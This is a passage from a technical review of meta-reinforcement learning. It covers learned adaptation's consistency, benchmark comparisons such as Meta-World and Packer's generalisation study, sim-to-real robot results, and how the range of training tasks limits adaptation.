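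### Consistency

A learning method is consistent if, given unlimited data from any task, it finds the best solution to that task. Ordinary gradient descent usually counts as consistent, and so does MAML, because it adapts by gradient descent. A frozen network that adapts through its memory has no such guarantee, because it learned how to adapt only from its training tasks.

A bandit shows what can go wrong. Suppose every training task has two arms, one that always pays a point and one that never does. The best strategy is to pull either arm once, stay if it pays and otherwise switch for good. A meta-trained network that learns this earns 99.5 points in 100 pulls. Now give it arms that pay with probability 0.6 and 0.4. If it happens to pull the better arm first, it stays with probability 0.6. If it pulls the worse arm first, it leaves with probability 0.6. Either way it settles on the better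 arm only 60% of the time, and from then on it earns an average of

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

per pull, for as long as it plays. More data does not help, because the network has learned that one pull settles the matter.

An ordinary learner that tries each arm ten times and then commits to whichever looks better earns only 90 points in 100 pulls on the training arms. On the new arms it finds the better one about 81% of the time and earns 55 points, against 52 for the meta-trained network. With more pulls, it can test for longer while using a smaller share of its pulls on testing, and its average approaches 0.6 points per pull. The meta-trained network's failure depends on the training tasks having no randomness at all. Wang and colleagues' networks, trained on easy but still random arms, coped well with harder ones.

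In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters for trained agents. They meta-trained each agent on one range of goals, let it adapt to a goal outside that range, and scored the result on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 1 is a network of the same design trained from scratch on the new task. They tested MAML and two memory-based methods, RL² and VariBAD. VariBAD trains a network to estimate what kind of environment the agent is in and passes the estimate to the policy. They then tested the two memory-based methods again, this time continuing ordinary gradient training on the new task.

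| Method | Reaching a point | Same, reward only near the goal | Running at a set speed | From set speed to running far | Between two robot bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², memory only | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², continued training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, memory only | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
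| VariBAD, continued training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With frozen weights, the memory-based agents barely adapted to tasks outside their range, and on the point-reaching task they did worse than an untrained network. Continued training mostly fixed this. The frozen agents had only a few episodes to adapt, while the others had between 2 and 10 million steps, so the table shows each method's final performance, not how quickly it adapts. Scores are averages over three training runs.

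MAML's score of 0.00 shows that a theoretically consistent method can fail in practice. In that test, the agent received reward only near the goal, and it explored only in the direction it had learned to head. Its rewards were all zero, so its gradients were zero and its weights never changed. The theoretical guarantee assumes data that the agent never collected. VariBAD did better because continued training changed its behaviour somewhat randomly, which sometimes sent it in the right direction.

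Meta-training can slow later learning. Memory-based agents that continued training on a point-reaching task took longer than a network starting from scratch to learn most goals outside their training range. In a running task, prior training tended to make learning faster only when the new target speed was closer to the old one than to zero.

Learned update rules fall between these cases. They change an agent's weights, so the agent isn't limited to solutions that a frozen network can express. But a rule's targets aren't guaranteed to lead to improvement in an environment unlike those where the rule was learned, as MetaGenRL's result on the lunar lander suggests. Xiong and colleagues did not test such rules, but they suspect that inconsistency would be harder to overcome with them.

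### Speed within the range, reach beyond it

A system that learns more about its training tasks needs less data on similar tasks but has more to unlearn on different ones. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) points out that the designer must therefore choose training tasks that cover whatever the agent will meet.

The same trade-off appears among update rules, depending on how people search for them. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared neural rules trained by evolution with short programs written by a language model. In one test, the rule replaced the part of PPO that discourages large changes to the policy. The language model's rules, which stayed close to PPO, did worse than the neural rules in the training environments but best of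 all the rules in new ones, helped by settings tuned separately for each test environment. The language model failed badly when a rule had to combine about a dozen unfamiliar inputs, which the neural rules could do. Goldie and colleagues learned each rule only once, so luck may account for some of the differences.

Language models can also fit a program closely to a single task. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of three standard algorithms, keeping the changes that raised the score. Scores improved for all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains between 32% and 84%. When the search began from strong open-source versions of one algorithm, the median gain fell to 2.6%, so much of the improvement had come from weak starting points. Most of these scores are on the tasks that guided the search, though some of the programs also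 worked on tasks not used in the search.

Some recent methods try to combine fast adaptation with broad generalisation. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MetaBFM, which has a setting for how strongly the training tasks' objectives shape the agent. Turning this influence off avoided the overfitting of ordinary meta-reinforcement learning when there were few objectives, and turning it up recovered that method's performance when there were many.

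Xiong and colleagues suggest adapting through memory first and continuing gradient training if the task turns out to be unfamiliar, which takes less computation. Training all the time can reduce performance on familiar tasks, which the frozen network already handled well, so the system needs a way to detect unfamiliar ones. This can be difficult. In the bandit, an arm that gives a reward on one pull and none on the next is enough to show that the task is unfamiliar, because no training arm did that. A stumble doesn't show that a walking robot's task is unfamiliar, because the robot probably stumbled in training too.

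## Direct comparisons with fixed policies

Few experiments compare adaptive and fixed policies on equal terms, and a small difference in set-up can determine the result. In Leung and colleagues' walking experiment, for example, the LSTM trained on a single robot body, so its training did not require it to adapt. A fair test uses a strong baseline and gives both policies comparable networks, the same training tasks and the same amount of experience in the new environment.

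### What a fair test holds equal

The two networks should be similar in size and ease of training, and they should receive the same observations. Recurrent networks are often harder to train than feedforward ones, so a recurrent policy can lose for reasons unrelated to adaptation. It can also win for such reasons. In *Dexterous Functional Grasping* (2023), a recurrent policy controlled a simulated robot hand with randomised physics better and more consistently than a feedforward one. The recurrent policy could adapt to the physics, but it could also use its memory to work out joint speeds, which the hand has no sensors for. For example, if a joint was at 0.30 radians a hundredth of a second ago and is at 0.34 now, it is turning at 4 radians per second, but a network that receives only the current position can't calculate this. Speed is useful even when the physics never changes. One check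 is to train both policies without varying the environment. If the recurrent policy still wins, adaptation can't be the whole explanation.

Both policies should also train on the same tasks for the same number of steps. A short training run still favours the fixed policy, because an adaptive policy has to learn how to tell environments apart as well as how to act in them.

Experimenters must then decide how much experience each policy gets in the new environment. A policy trained on two-episode trials has learned to adapt within two episodes. If the fixed policy gets two million steps of fine-tuning, the comparison measures final performance, not how quickly each policy adapts.

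The last choice is which policy to compare against. To test whether a policy should change during use, the best baseline is a memoryless policy trained with the same randomisation. A policy trained in a single environment is too easy to beat, and a fine-tuned policy also changes during use.

### Ordinary training, robust training and RL²

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested several methods under the same protocol. They used six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and made three versions of each. The default version had fixed physical parameters. The random version drew them from a range around the default values, and the extreme version drew them from just outside that range. For example, a pendulum's length was 1 in the default version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random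 one, and between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5 in the extreme one.

The study compared RL² with two ordinary algorithms, PPO and A2C, and with a robust method called EPOpt. EPOpt runs a batch of episodes in different environments and, after an initial phase, trains only on the 10% with the lowest reward. Every method trained for 15,000 episodes. For RL², these were divided into 7,500 trials of two episodes each, and it was scored on the second episode, after it had had a chance to adapt.

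The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks. Interpolation means training and testing on the random version. Extrapolation combines three tests outside the training range: from default to random, from default to extreme and from random to extreme.

| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feedforward | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81 | 72 | 61 |
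| PPO | Feedforward | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 27 | 41 | 22 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feedforward | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22 | 30 | 21 |

RL² did much worse than ordinary training, but the "Default" column shows that on most tasks it never learned even the version that did not vary, so most of the problem was in learning the tasks rather than in generalising. With PPO, the recurrent network seems to be the cause, since plain PPO also failed with it. With A2C, the recurrent network learned well without RL² (81%) and badly with it (46%), so the cause must be something RL² adds, such as the extra inputs or the memory that carries over between episodes. RL² with A2C did succeed on the pendulum, scoring close to 100% on the default and random versions and 82% on extrapolation.

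The recurrent version of plain A2C can also adapt, at least within an episode, but it did slightly worse than the feedforward version on new parameters. Adaptation could add little because the agent saw the full state, and changes of mass or length usually overlap in Benad and colleagues' sense, so one memoryless policy can handle most of them. EPOpt did better than plain PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions and worse on the other three. With A2C, EPOpt generally failed to learn.

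These results are eight years old, and the training runs were tiny by later standards. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so no method had more than 15 million steps of experience, while AdA trained for 100 billion. The study is therefore weak evidence about what learned adaptation can do at scale, but better evidence that ordinary training on varied environments is a strong baseline. *MetaLoco* later supported the second conclusion, as its memoryless policy came within a few points of the recurrent one on new robot bodies.

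### Meta-World: new kinds of task

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-World* that most tests of meta-learning varied only details within a single task, such as a pendulum's length. They also argued that an agent has little hope of quickly learning to open a door if it has never encountered a door or anything like one. They built 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or inserting a peg, with varying object and goal positions. In the ML10 test, an agent trains on ten of these tasks and then has to learn five others from a small amount of experience. ML45 uses 45 training tasks and five new ones. In both tests, the agent has to work out for itself which task it faces.

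They tested RL², MAML and PEARL, a method that compresses an agent's recent experience into an estimate of the task and gives the estimate to the policy. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, new tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

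On ML10, RL²'s success rate was 42.5 points higher than MAML's on the training families but only 4.2 points higher on the new ones, so almost none of its extra skill carried over. On ML45, MAML did better than RL² on the new families. All these figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because each one averages the highest success rates reached during training.

Meta-World did not test a fixed policy on new task families. Yu and colleagues trained multi-task policies but scored them only on their training tasks, where the best reached 68.3% on ten tasks and 38.5% on fifty. The benchmark therefore measures how far learned adaptation reaches, but not whether it beats a fixed policy. Some of the success on new families may not involve adaptation. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks, and they point out that closing a drawer and pushing a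 block can be nearly the same task for some starting positions. A policy that pushes whatever is in front of it would solve some of those cases.

A small rerun of MAML on ML10 fits this suspicion. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025), the agent's success rate was 21.0% on the training tasks and 13.2% on the new ones. Almost all the success on new tasks came from closing a door (42%) and sweeping an object into a target (20%), and the training tasks had included opening a door and sweeping. The agent opened drawers 4% of the time and never pulled a lever or placed an object on a shelf. Atamuradov used only eight training tasks and a short training run, so the low totals are weak evidence about MAML in general, but the pattern across tasks is informative.

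### What Meta-World+ corrected

Meta-World's reward functions changed without documentation, and researchers kept comparing scores from the two versions. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) separated the versions in *Meta-World+*. In the task of picking up an object and placing it at a target, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one stops at 10. One multi-task method solved 26.2% of the ten-task set under the old rewards and 73.6% under the new ones.

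McLean and colleagues ran the adaptive methods, MAML and RL², ten times each under both the old and new rewards. MAML did equally well under either, and RL² matched it under the new rewards but did much worse under the old ones. This is probably because RL² takes the raw reward as an input, and an input that varies between zero and several hundred disrupts training. MAML uses rewards only to compute its updates, which this implementation rescaled. So the old ranking of RL² and MAML partly reflected the size of the rewards. The weak results on new task families were not an artefact of reward size, though, and McLean and colleagues still call both methods' performance modest.

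The set-ups also differ in whether a meta-learning agent can see the goal's position. McLean and colleagues' version hides it, while *METTA* shows it in ML10 and ML45, following a convention among competing methods. An agent that can see the goal needs its memory only to work out which family of task it faces and how the objects behave, so its score is not comparable with that of an agent that must also find the goal.

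Later methods have not produced a clear winner. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven adaptive methods on the five new tasks of ML10, averaging over the course of training. MAML, which along with RL² is the oldest of the seven, had the best average rank at 2.25, ahead of the paper's own method (2.50), ECET (2.54) and RL² (3.10). The order depended heavily on the task. RL² was best at opening a drawer, ECET was best at sweeping, and the methods nearly tied on the shelf task, perhaps because hardly any of them could do it. *METTA*, published ten months later, beat ECET by a wide margin.

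Demonstrations help policies adapt to new tasks. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) fine-tunes an imitation policy on a few demonstrations of each new task and reaches 56.8% on ML10's new tasks and 37.5% on ML45's, compared with 87.2% and 79.1% on the training tasks. RL² and the agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* had no demonstrations. The latter's success on ML45's five new tasks stayed near zero when it adapted only by inferring the task.

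### Fine-tuning against meta-learning

By 2020, image recognition researchers had found that training one network on a lot of data and fine-tuning it often matched meta-learning. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the same was true for agents. They trained a policy on many tasks at once, fine-tuned it on each new task, and compared it with Reptile, PEARL and RL² on three sets of image-based tasks.

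**New levels of one game.** In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The agents trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels for 100 million steps, then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new levels. The fine-tuned multi-task policy did best, however many levels it had trained on. Reptile also improved, but less. RL², which adapted only through its memory, did not improve.

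RLBench is a set of simulated manipulation tasks for the same robot arm, and it rewards the agent only for success. Mandi and colleagues trained agents on ten of eleven tasks and tested them on the other, repeating this with five different test tasks. The fine-tuned policy did as well as Reptile, and both did far better than PEARL or an agent trained from scratch. They did so even without a demonstration of the new task, although the agents had received five demonstrations of each training task.

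On Atari, the agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps to learn each of five others. None of the pretrained agents reliably outperformed training from scratch. For example, pretraining with Reptile on ten games clearly helped on Assault but made learning worse on Ms Pacman. The games have so little in common that there may be little to transfer.

Mandi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning performed as well as meta-learning or better, and used less compute. RL² was tested only on CoinRun, because the base algorithms in the other two tests learn from stored experience, which RL² cannot use. The evidence against memory on new tasks therefore comes mostly from PEARL. On RLBench, PEARL's scores started at the same level as the other methods' but did not improve. The researchers suspect that PEARL never learned to use its estimate of the task. The training tasks looked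 so different that a single image was enough to tell them apart, so the policy did not need its record of experience to identify the task.

Mandi and colleagues deliberately assumed that an agent can always tell which task it faces from one observation. But under the theory of the epistemic POMDP, agents should use memory because they are uncertain about their environment. If every training task is obvious from one observation, an adaptive policy has little opportunity to learn to adapt. The assumption is still realistic, since a robot can usually see whether a drawer or a cup is in front of it.

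The best-performing policy in these tests also changes during use, so the study compares ordinary adaptation with learned adaptation. Its evidence about fixed policies comes from the scores before adaptation. On RLBench, the multi-task, Reptile and PEARL agents started at about the same level on new tasks, and the two that took gradient steps then pulled ahead. A fixed policy would have stayed at that starting level. If anything, the results favour adapting by the simplest available method over staying fixed.

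They also provide little evidence about fast adaptation. A robot that acts 50 times a second would need about 11 hours to take 2 million steps, while an agent that adapts through memory is meant to adapt in seconds or minutes.

The amount of experience also matters in Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation*. They trained a policy in a single simulated environment, then fine-tuned it to copy a few recordings of an expert controlling a changed body, such as one with longer limbs or a different mass. With a medium or large number of recordings, fine-tuning was competitive with meta-learning methods trained on many environments and many experts. They don't claim this for the smallest numbers of recordings, where having learned how to adapt should matter most.

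Mandi and colleagues recommended comparing every new meta-learning method with a fine-tuned baseline, citing a 2021 result by Anand and colleagues in which fine-tuning beat both RL² and MAML on Meta-World. This advice is not always followed. For example, the seven methods in the 2025 ranking on ML10 are all adaptive by design, and none is a plain fine-tuned policy.

### Memory on real robots

Robotics provides cleaner tests of whether a policy should adapt during use. Engineers often train two networks, one with memory and one without, using the same algorithm and the same randomised simulator. They then run both on a real machine, which is the new environment, without further training.

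In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Their simulator varied 95 quantities, such as the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. They compared an LSTM with a memoryless network and with a feedforward network that received its last eight states and actions. The policies received the speeds of the arm and the puck directly, so they didn't need memory to infer them.

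| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Feedforward with last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The LSTM did best, and it still succeeded 91% of the time after the experimenters attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck. But there were few trials, and the LSTM failed three of 28 while the memoryless policy failed four of 12. If the two were equally good, the memoryless policy would get at least four of those seven failures by chance about one time in ten. Randomisation made a far larger and more certain difference than memory, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real arm.

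A year later, OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) provided stronger evidence for memory. A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. The score was the number of successful rotations in a row, up to 50, before the hand dropped the block or took too long. Over ten trials, the median score was 13 for the LSTM, 3 for a memoryless policy, and 3.5 for a memoryless policy trained with a recurrent critic. Four of the LSTM's trials went past 25 rotations, while neither memoryless policy went past 15 in any trial.

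The project also checked whether the memoryless network could do the task at all. In a simulator without randomisation, it reached the same performance as the LSTM in the same amount of training. It therefore had the capacity to do the task and received enough information, so its failure came with the variation. The LSTM's memory also held information about the block. After five seconds of handling, the network's internal state could be used to predict, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Memory did not remove the need for varied training, though. A policy trained without randomisation had a median of 0 rotations on the real hand. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 years without it.

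The hand often broke, and repairs changed it slightly. The trials with different networks took place at different times, so some of the gap could come from the state of the hand, though a fourfold difference is hard to explain that way.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, went further by automatically widening the range of simulated conditions during training. They report clear signs that policies with a memory had learned to adapt during use, although no special meta-learning algorithm was used to train them. Combining domain randomisation with a memory thus produced something like RL².

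### Walking robots

The evidence on walking is more mixed. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) trained ten LSTMs and ten feedforward networks with randomised dynamics, and the same number without. Without randomisation, the LSTMs earned far more reward than the feedforward networks in the simulator but did about as well on the real robot, probably because the LSTMs had overfitted to the simulator's exact physics. The LSTMs trained with randomisation kept walking longest when tested on ten random sets of physical parameters.

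*Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) is a counterexample in which a memoryless policy trained with randomisation did best in every experiment on a real humanoid. Adding a history of past observations did not help it step in place. In simulation, an LSTM policy started with the lowest reward and ended roughly level with the others. It never ran on the robot because it might have been too slow for real-time control, a limitation that simulated comparisons usually ignore.

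Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation), reduced this cost by splitting the work between two networks. Their method has four steps:

1. In the simulator, describe the environment with 17 numbers, such as friction, load and the strength of the motors, and let a small network compress them into eight.
2. Train a walking policy that receives those eight numbers along with the robot's state, so that it learns how to walk in each kind of environment.
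3. Train a second network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. The simulator supplies the right answers, so this needs no reward.
4. On the real robot, which cannot measure the 17 numbers, let the second network supply its estimate ten times a second while the policy acts a hundred times a second.

In the third step, the robot walks using the second network's own estimates, including its bad early ones, so the network learns from stumbles as well as smooth walking. The network only has to estimate the eight numbers that determine how the robot should move, not the true friction. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single policy that took the history directly, but it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation.

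Kumar and colleagues wanted a less cautious alternative to robust policies. Their four-legged robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and hiking trails without a failure. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70% going down stairs, although it had not trained on stairs or sinking ground. It adapted in under a second, while an earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking in each new setting. The success rates do not show how much of this success came from the estimates and how much from the simulator's rough, varied terrain, on which a memoryless policy could also train.

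The strongest recent results come from *LocoFormer*, which extended the same idea to the robot's whole body. It trained a transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels. The transformer can draw on up to about 18 seconds of past experience, and it keeps that memory after a fall. The researchers tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, over rough ground and with widely varied physics. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows results for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles and the hardest of the ten.

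| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network (GRU), same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer given the robot's measurements, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Expert trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A policy that had not trained on these robots scored within a few hundredths of specialists trained on each one. The GRU also had a memory and trained on the same robots as that policy, but it did badly, so adaptation depends heavily on the architecture. Giving the policy the robot's exact measurements was also not enough when its memory covered only 64 steps, a little more than a second.

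LocoFormer performed almost as well as the expert but took about 500 times as much computation, so an expert is the better choice for one robot that will never change. The comparison does not show which policy generalises better to unseen environments, because the expert's robot was already familiar to it. It also does not isolate the effect of memory, because it includes no memoryless policy trained on the same 100,000 robots.

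When the researchers locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs within two to three seconds, although its training had included no three-legged robots. After they removed its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before finding that large swings of the thigh moved it forward. A two-legged configuration without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. The researchers did not run a fixed policy in these physical tests, though a fixed policy could not have learned from its falls. Najarro and Risi's plastic networks also did better than fixed ones, and kept walking with an injury that stopped the fixed networks.

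### The comparisons side by side

The table leaves out Meta-World, which did not test any fixed or fine-tuned policy on new tasks, and Rapid Motor Adaptation, which reports success rates on real terrain without comparing them with another method's.

| Study | Rival to the adaptive policy | Kind of novelty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packer and colleagues | Memoryless and robust policies | Changed physical parameters, inside and outside the training range | Rivals; RL² often failed to learn |
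| Mandi and colleagues, CoinRun | Multi-task policy, fine-tuned | New levels of a known game | Fine-tuned policy |
| Mandi and colleagues, RLBench | Multi-task policy, fine-tuned | New tasks for the same arm | Tie with Reptile; PEARL far behind |
| Mandi and colleagues, Atari | Fine-tuning and training from scratch | New games | None |
| Patacchiola and colleagues | Policy from one environment, fine-tuned | Changed bodies | Tie, given enough recordings |
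| Peng and colleagues | Memoryless policy, same randomisation | Real robot arm | LSTM, on few trials |
| *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* | Memoryless policy, same randomisation | Real robot hand | LSTM, clearly |
| *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* | Memoryless policy, same randomisation | Random physical parameters | LSTM |
| *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* | Memoryless policy, same randomisation | Real humanoid | Memoryless policy; LSTM not run on the robot |
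| *MetaLoco* | Memoryless policy, same training bodies | 40 new four-legged bodies | Recurrent network, narrowly |
| *LocoFormer* | Expert trained on each test robot | Ten new robots | Expert, narrowly, on a robot it knew |

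## How the range of training tasks limits adaptation

LocoFormer adapted to robots it had never controlled, but RL² and MAML solved only about a third of the new kinds of task in Meta-World. The tasks they had trained on probably explain part of this gap. During meta-training, an agent learns which differences between tasks matter, and it then explores only to detect those differences. If a new environment differs in some other way, an adaptive policy can fail as badly as a fixed one.

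### Searching only where the goals used to be

Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, trained agents to search a small grid for a hidden goal. The agent gained 1 point for each step it spent on the goal and lost 0.1 for each step it spent elsewhere. The goal stayed in the same place for four episodes of 30 steps, and two episodes were long enough to visit every cell. The goal was always in one of 18 cells during training and in one of 27 others during the test.

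RL² learned to search the 18 training cells as well as possible. On the test cells, its score was high early in training, then declined. This is meta-overfitting, in which an agent learns to adapt only within the range of its training tasks. An agent that never finds the goal loses 3 points in each episode, as does a fixed policy that repeats the same unsuccessful route.

The training tasks act as the agent's prior in Bayes' rule, so it doesn't look elsewhere when the 18 cells where training put the goal are empty. After it has found $n$ of them empty, each remaining one has a probability of $1/(18-n)$, and each of the 27 other cells still has a probability of zero. Once it has ruled out all 18, the rule gives 0/0, so it provides no guidance on where to search next. If training had put the goal in the other 27 cells 1% of the time, the agent would still search the 18 usual cells first, but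 after finding them empty it would give each of the others a probability of 1/27 and go on searching.

*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simpler agent, which explores at random until it hits the goal and then returns there in every later episode. If a random episode ends at the goal with probability $d$, the agent needs $1/d$ episodes on average to find it. The agent that does best in training visits each cell in proportion to the square root of how often the goal is there, the same rule as in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game. On the grid above, with 1% of training goals in the 27 unusual cells, this agent would need about 20 episodes to find a goal in a usual cell and about 246 to find one in an unusual cell. If no training goals were in the unusual cells, it would never find a goal there.

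An agent may fail to adapt even after it finds the goal. Lee and Chung point out that the network may store unfamiliar experience incorrectly in memory, and that even a correct record is useless if the policy has never learned to act on one like it.

### Training tasks that never require adaptation

An agent can also finish meta-training without learning to adapt at all. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorisation problem. Their main example is a network that estimates from a picture how far an object has turned from its reference position. For each object, the network first receives a few pictures labelled with the correct angles. If one of these shows a mug at 10°, and a new picture shows it turned 30° further, the answer is 40°. But if training includes only a few objects, the network can memorise each one's reference position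 and ignore the labelled pictures. It then makes few errors in training but fails on a new object, because only the labelled pictures reveal that object's reference position.

The formal definition is

$$I(\hat{y};\, \mathcal{D} \mid x, \theta) = 0,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled examples, $x$ the new picture, $\theta$ the trained weights and $\hat{y}$ the network's answer. $I$ measures how much the examples affect the answer. When it is zero, the network gives the same answer whatever examples it receives, so it behaves like a fixed policy even though its design allows it to adapt.

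MAML can settle on initial weights that already solve every training task, which leaves the inner loop almost nothing to correct. Gradient steps still work on a new task, but training did not select the initial weights for fast learning. A network that takes the examples as input adapts less well if it can solve every training task without them, because it never learns to use them.

Designers can prevent memorisation by making the tasks mutually exclusive, so that no single function solves them all. In image sorting, they shuffle the labels, so that dogs are class 1 in one task and class 3 in the next, and the model has to use each task's examples to work out the labels. This isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues describe a system that suggests medication from a patient's symptoms and medical history. Its designers can't assign drugs to symptoms at random, so the system may learn to recognise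 the patients in its training data and ignore their histories.

One remedy is to penalise the network for the information it stores in its weights. A network that has memorised every task must store all the answers, while one that adapts needs to store only the method for finding them. Without the penalty, MAML and a method that takes examples as input sometimes did little better than chance on new tasks, and both adapted much better with it. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) seems to disagree, since it describes a single function for all the training tasks as the simplest solution. Both may be right, because the answers to a few tasks take little room to store. That room grows with every task added to training, while the method stays the same size.

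These experiments involved prediction, not agents that choose actions, but something similar may have happened to PEARL on RLBench, where one image was enough to identify each training task. Lee and Chung saw a similar problem in the part of their system that predicts rewards. It memorised the training goals and predicted no reward at the test goals, whatever the agent had experienced. When they randomly blanked out 70% of its information about the agent's position, it had to rely on the agent's experience instead.

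### Varying the environment and varying the objective

Tasks can differ in how the environment works and in what the agent has to achieve. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that variety in one does not make up for a lack of variety in the other. Their test environment, ColorGrid, is a square grid in which each cell gives its own reward, and the agent has to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. A hidden shuffle relabels the cells, so the agent cannot see its true position, and its apparent position jumps to an unrelated part of the grid whenever it moves to a neighbouring cell. The shuffle determines how the environment works, the map of rewards determines the objective, and the agent has to work out both. A nine-by-nine grid has 81!, or about $6 \times 10^{120}$, possible shuffles.

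One study varied the number of training shuffles and the number of training reward maps separately, and gave the agent six episodes in each test task. A version of RL² did better on new tasks as either number grew, but the gap between its performance on training and test tasks closed only when training included many of both.

They compared it with a behaviour foundation model, which trains without rewards. The model learns a list of features $\phi(s)$ for each state $s$, and a policy for any objective of the form

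$$r(s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot z,$$

where $z$ is a list of weights. In a new task, the agent only has to find the $z$ that fits the rewards it has received, which it can do by ordinary regression. Suppose there are two features, and cell A has the features (1, 0) and cell B (0, 1). If A pays 2 and B pays 5, then $z$ is (2, 5), and a cell with the features (1, 1) should pay 7 even if the agent has never been there. The policy for that $z$ already exists, so the agent can go straight to the cell.

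With a single shuffle, the behaviour model adapted to new reward maps, and the number of maps in training made no difference because the model never used them. With several shuffles, its performance collapsed because it could not tell the environments apart and so learned an average of the behaviours that suited each. The comparison slightly favoured the behaviour model, because both methods learned from recordings of random behaviour and RL² does much better when it gathers its own data.

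The researchers found the same averaging in a simulated humanoid robot that copies recorded movements. They trained one model without wind or changes in gravity, another with both, and a third with both plus a network that infers the conditions from recent experience. In familiar conditions, the average errors in joint position were 117, 133 and 122, so varied training increased the error and the inference removed most of that increase. In conditions outside the training range, the errors were 195, 152 and 146. Most of the improvement there came from varied training and only a little from the inference, much as randomisation mattered more than memory for Peng and colleagues' robot arm.

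### MetaBFM

Grigsby and colleagues combined the two approaches in MetaBFM. A transformer turns the agent's history into an estimate of the environment, which the behaviour model receives as an extra input. The transformer learns by predicting what will happen next and which action led from one state to another. Behaviour models need data from all over an environment, so the agent also gets a bonus for reaching states that are new to it in the current trial.

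The policy chooses actions that score highly on

$$(1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{inferred}} + \alpha\, Q_{\text{reward}}.$$

The first term is the expected return under the objective that the agent has inferred by regression. The second is the expected return from a mixture of the exploration bonus and the task's actual reward, where $\beta$ is the share of the actual reward. With $\alpha = 0$, the agent relies on inference. With $\alpha = 1$, it is an ordinary meta-learner if $\beta = 1$ and only explores if $\beta = 0$. One trained network can run in any of these modes.

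In one experiment, the agent is a point on a plane, and a hidden wind adds a constant push to its movement at each step. If the agent tries to move by (0.10, 0) and actually moves by (0.02, 0.05), the wind is (−0.08, 0.05). The goal lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1 around the start. Training included winds in every direction but no goals in the upper-left quarter of the circle, and the test used goals in that quarter.

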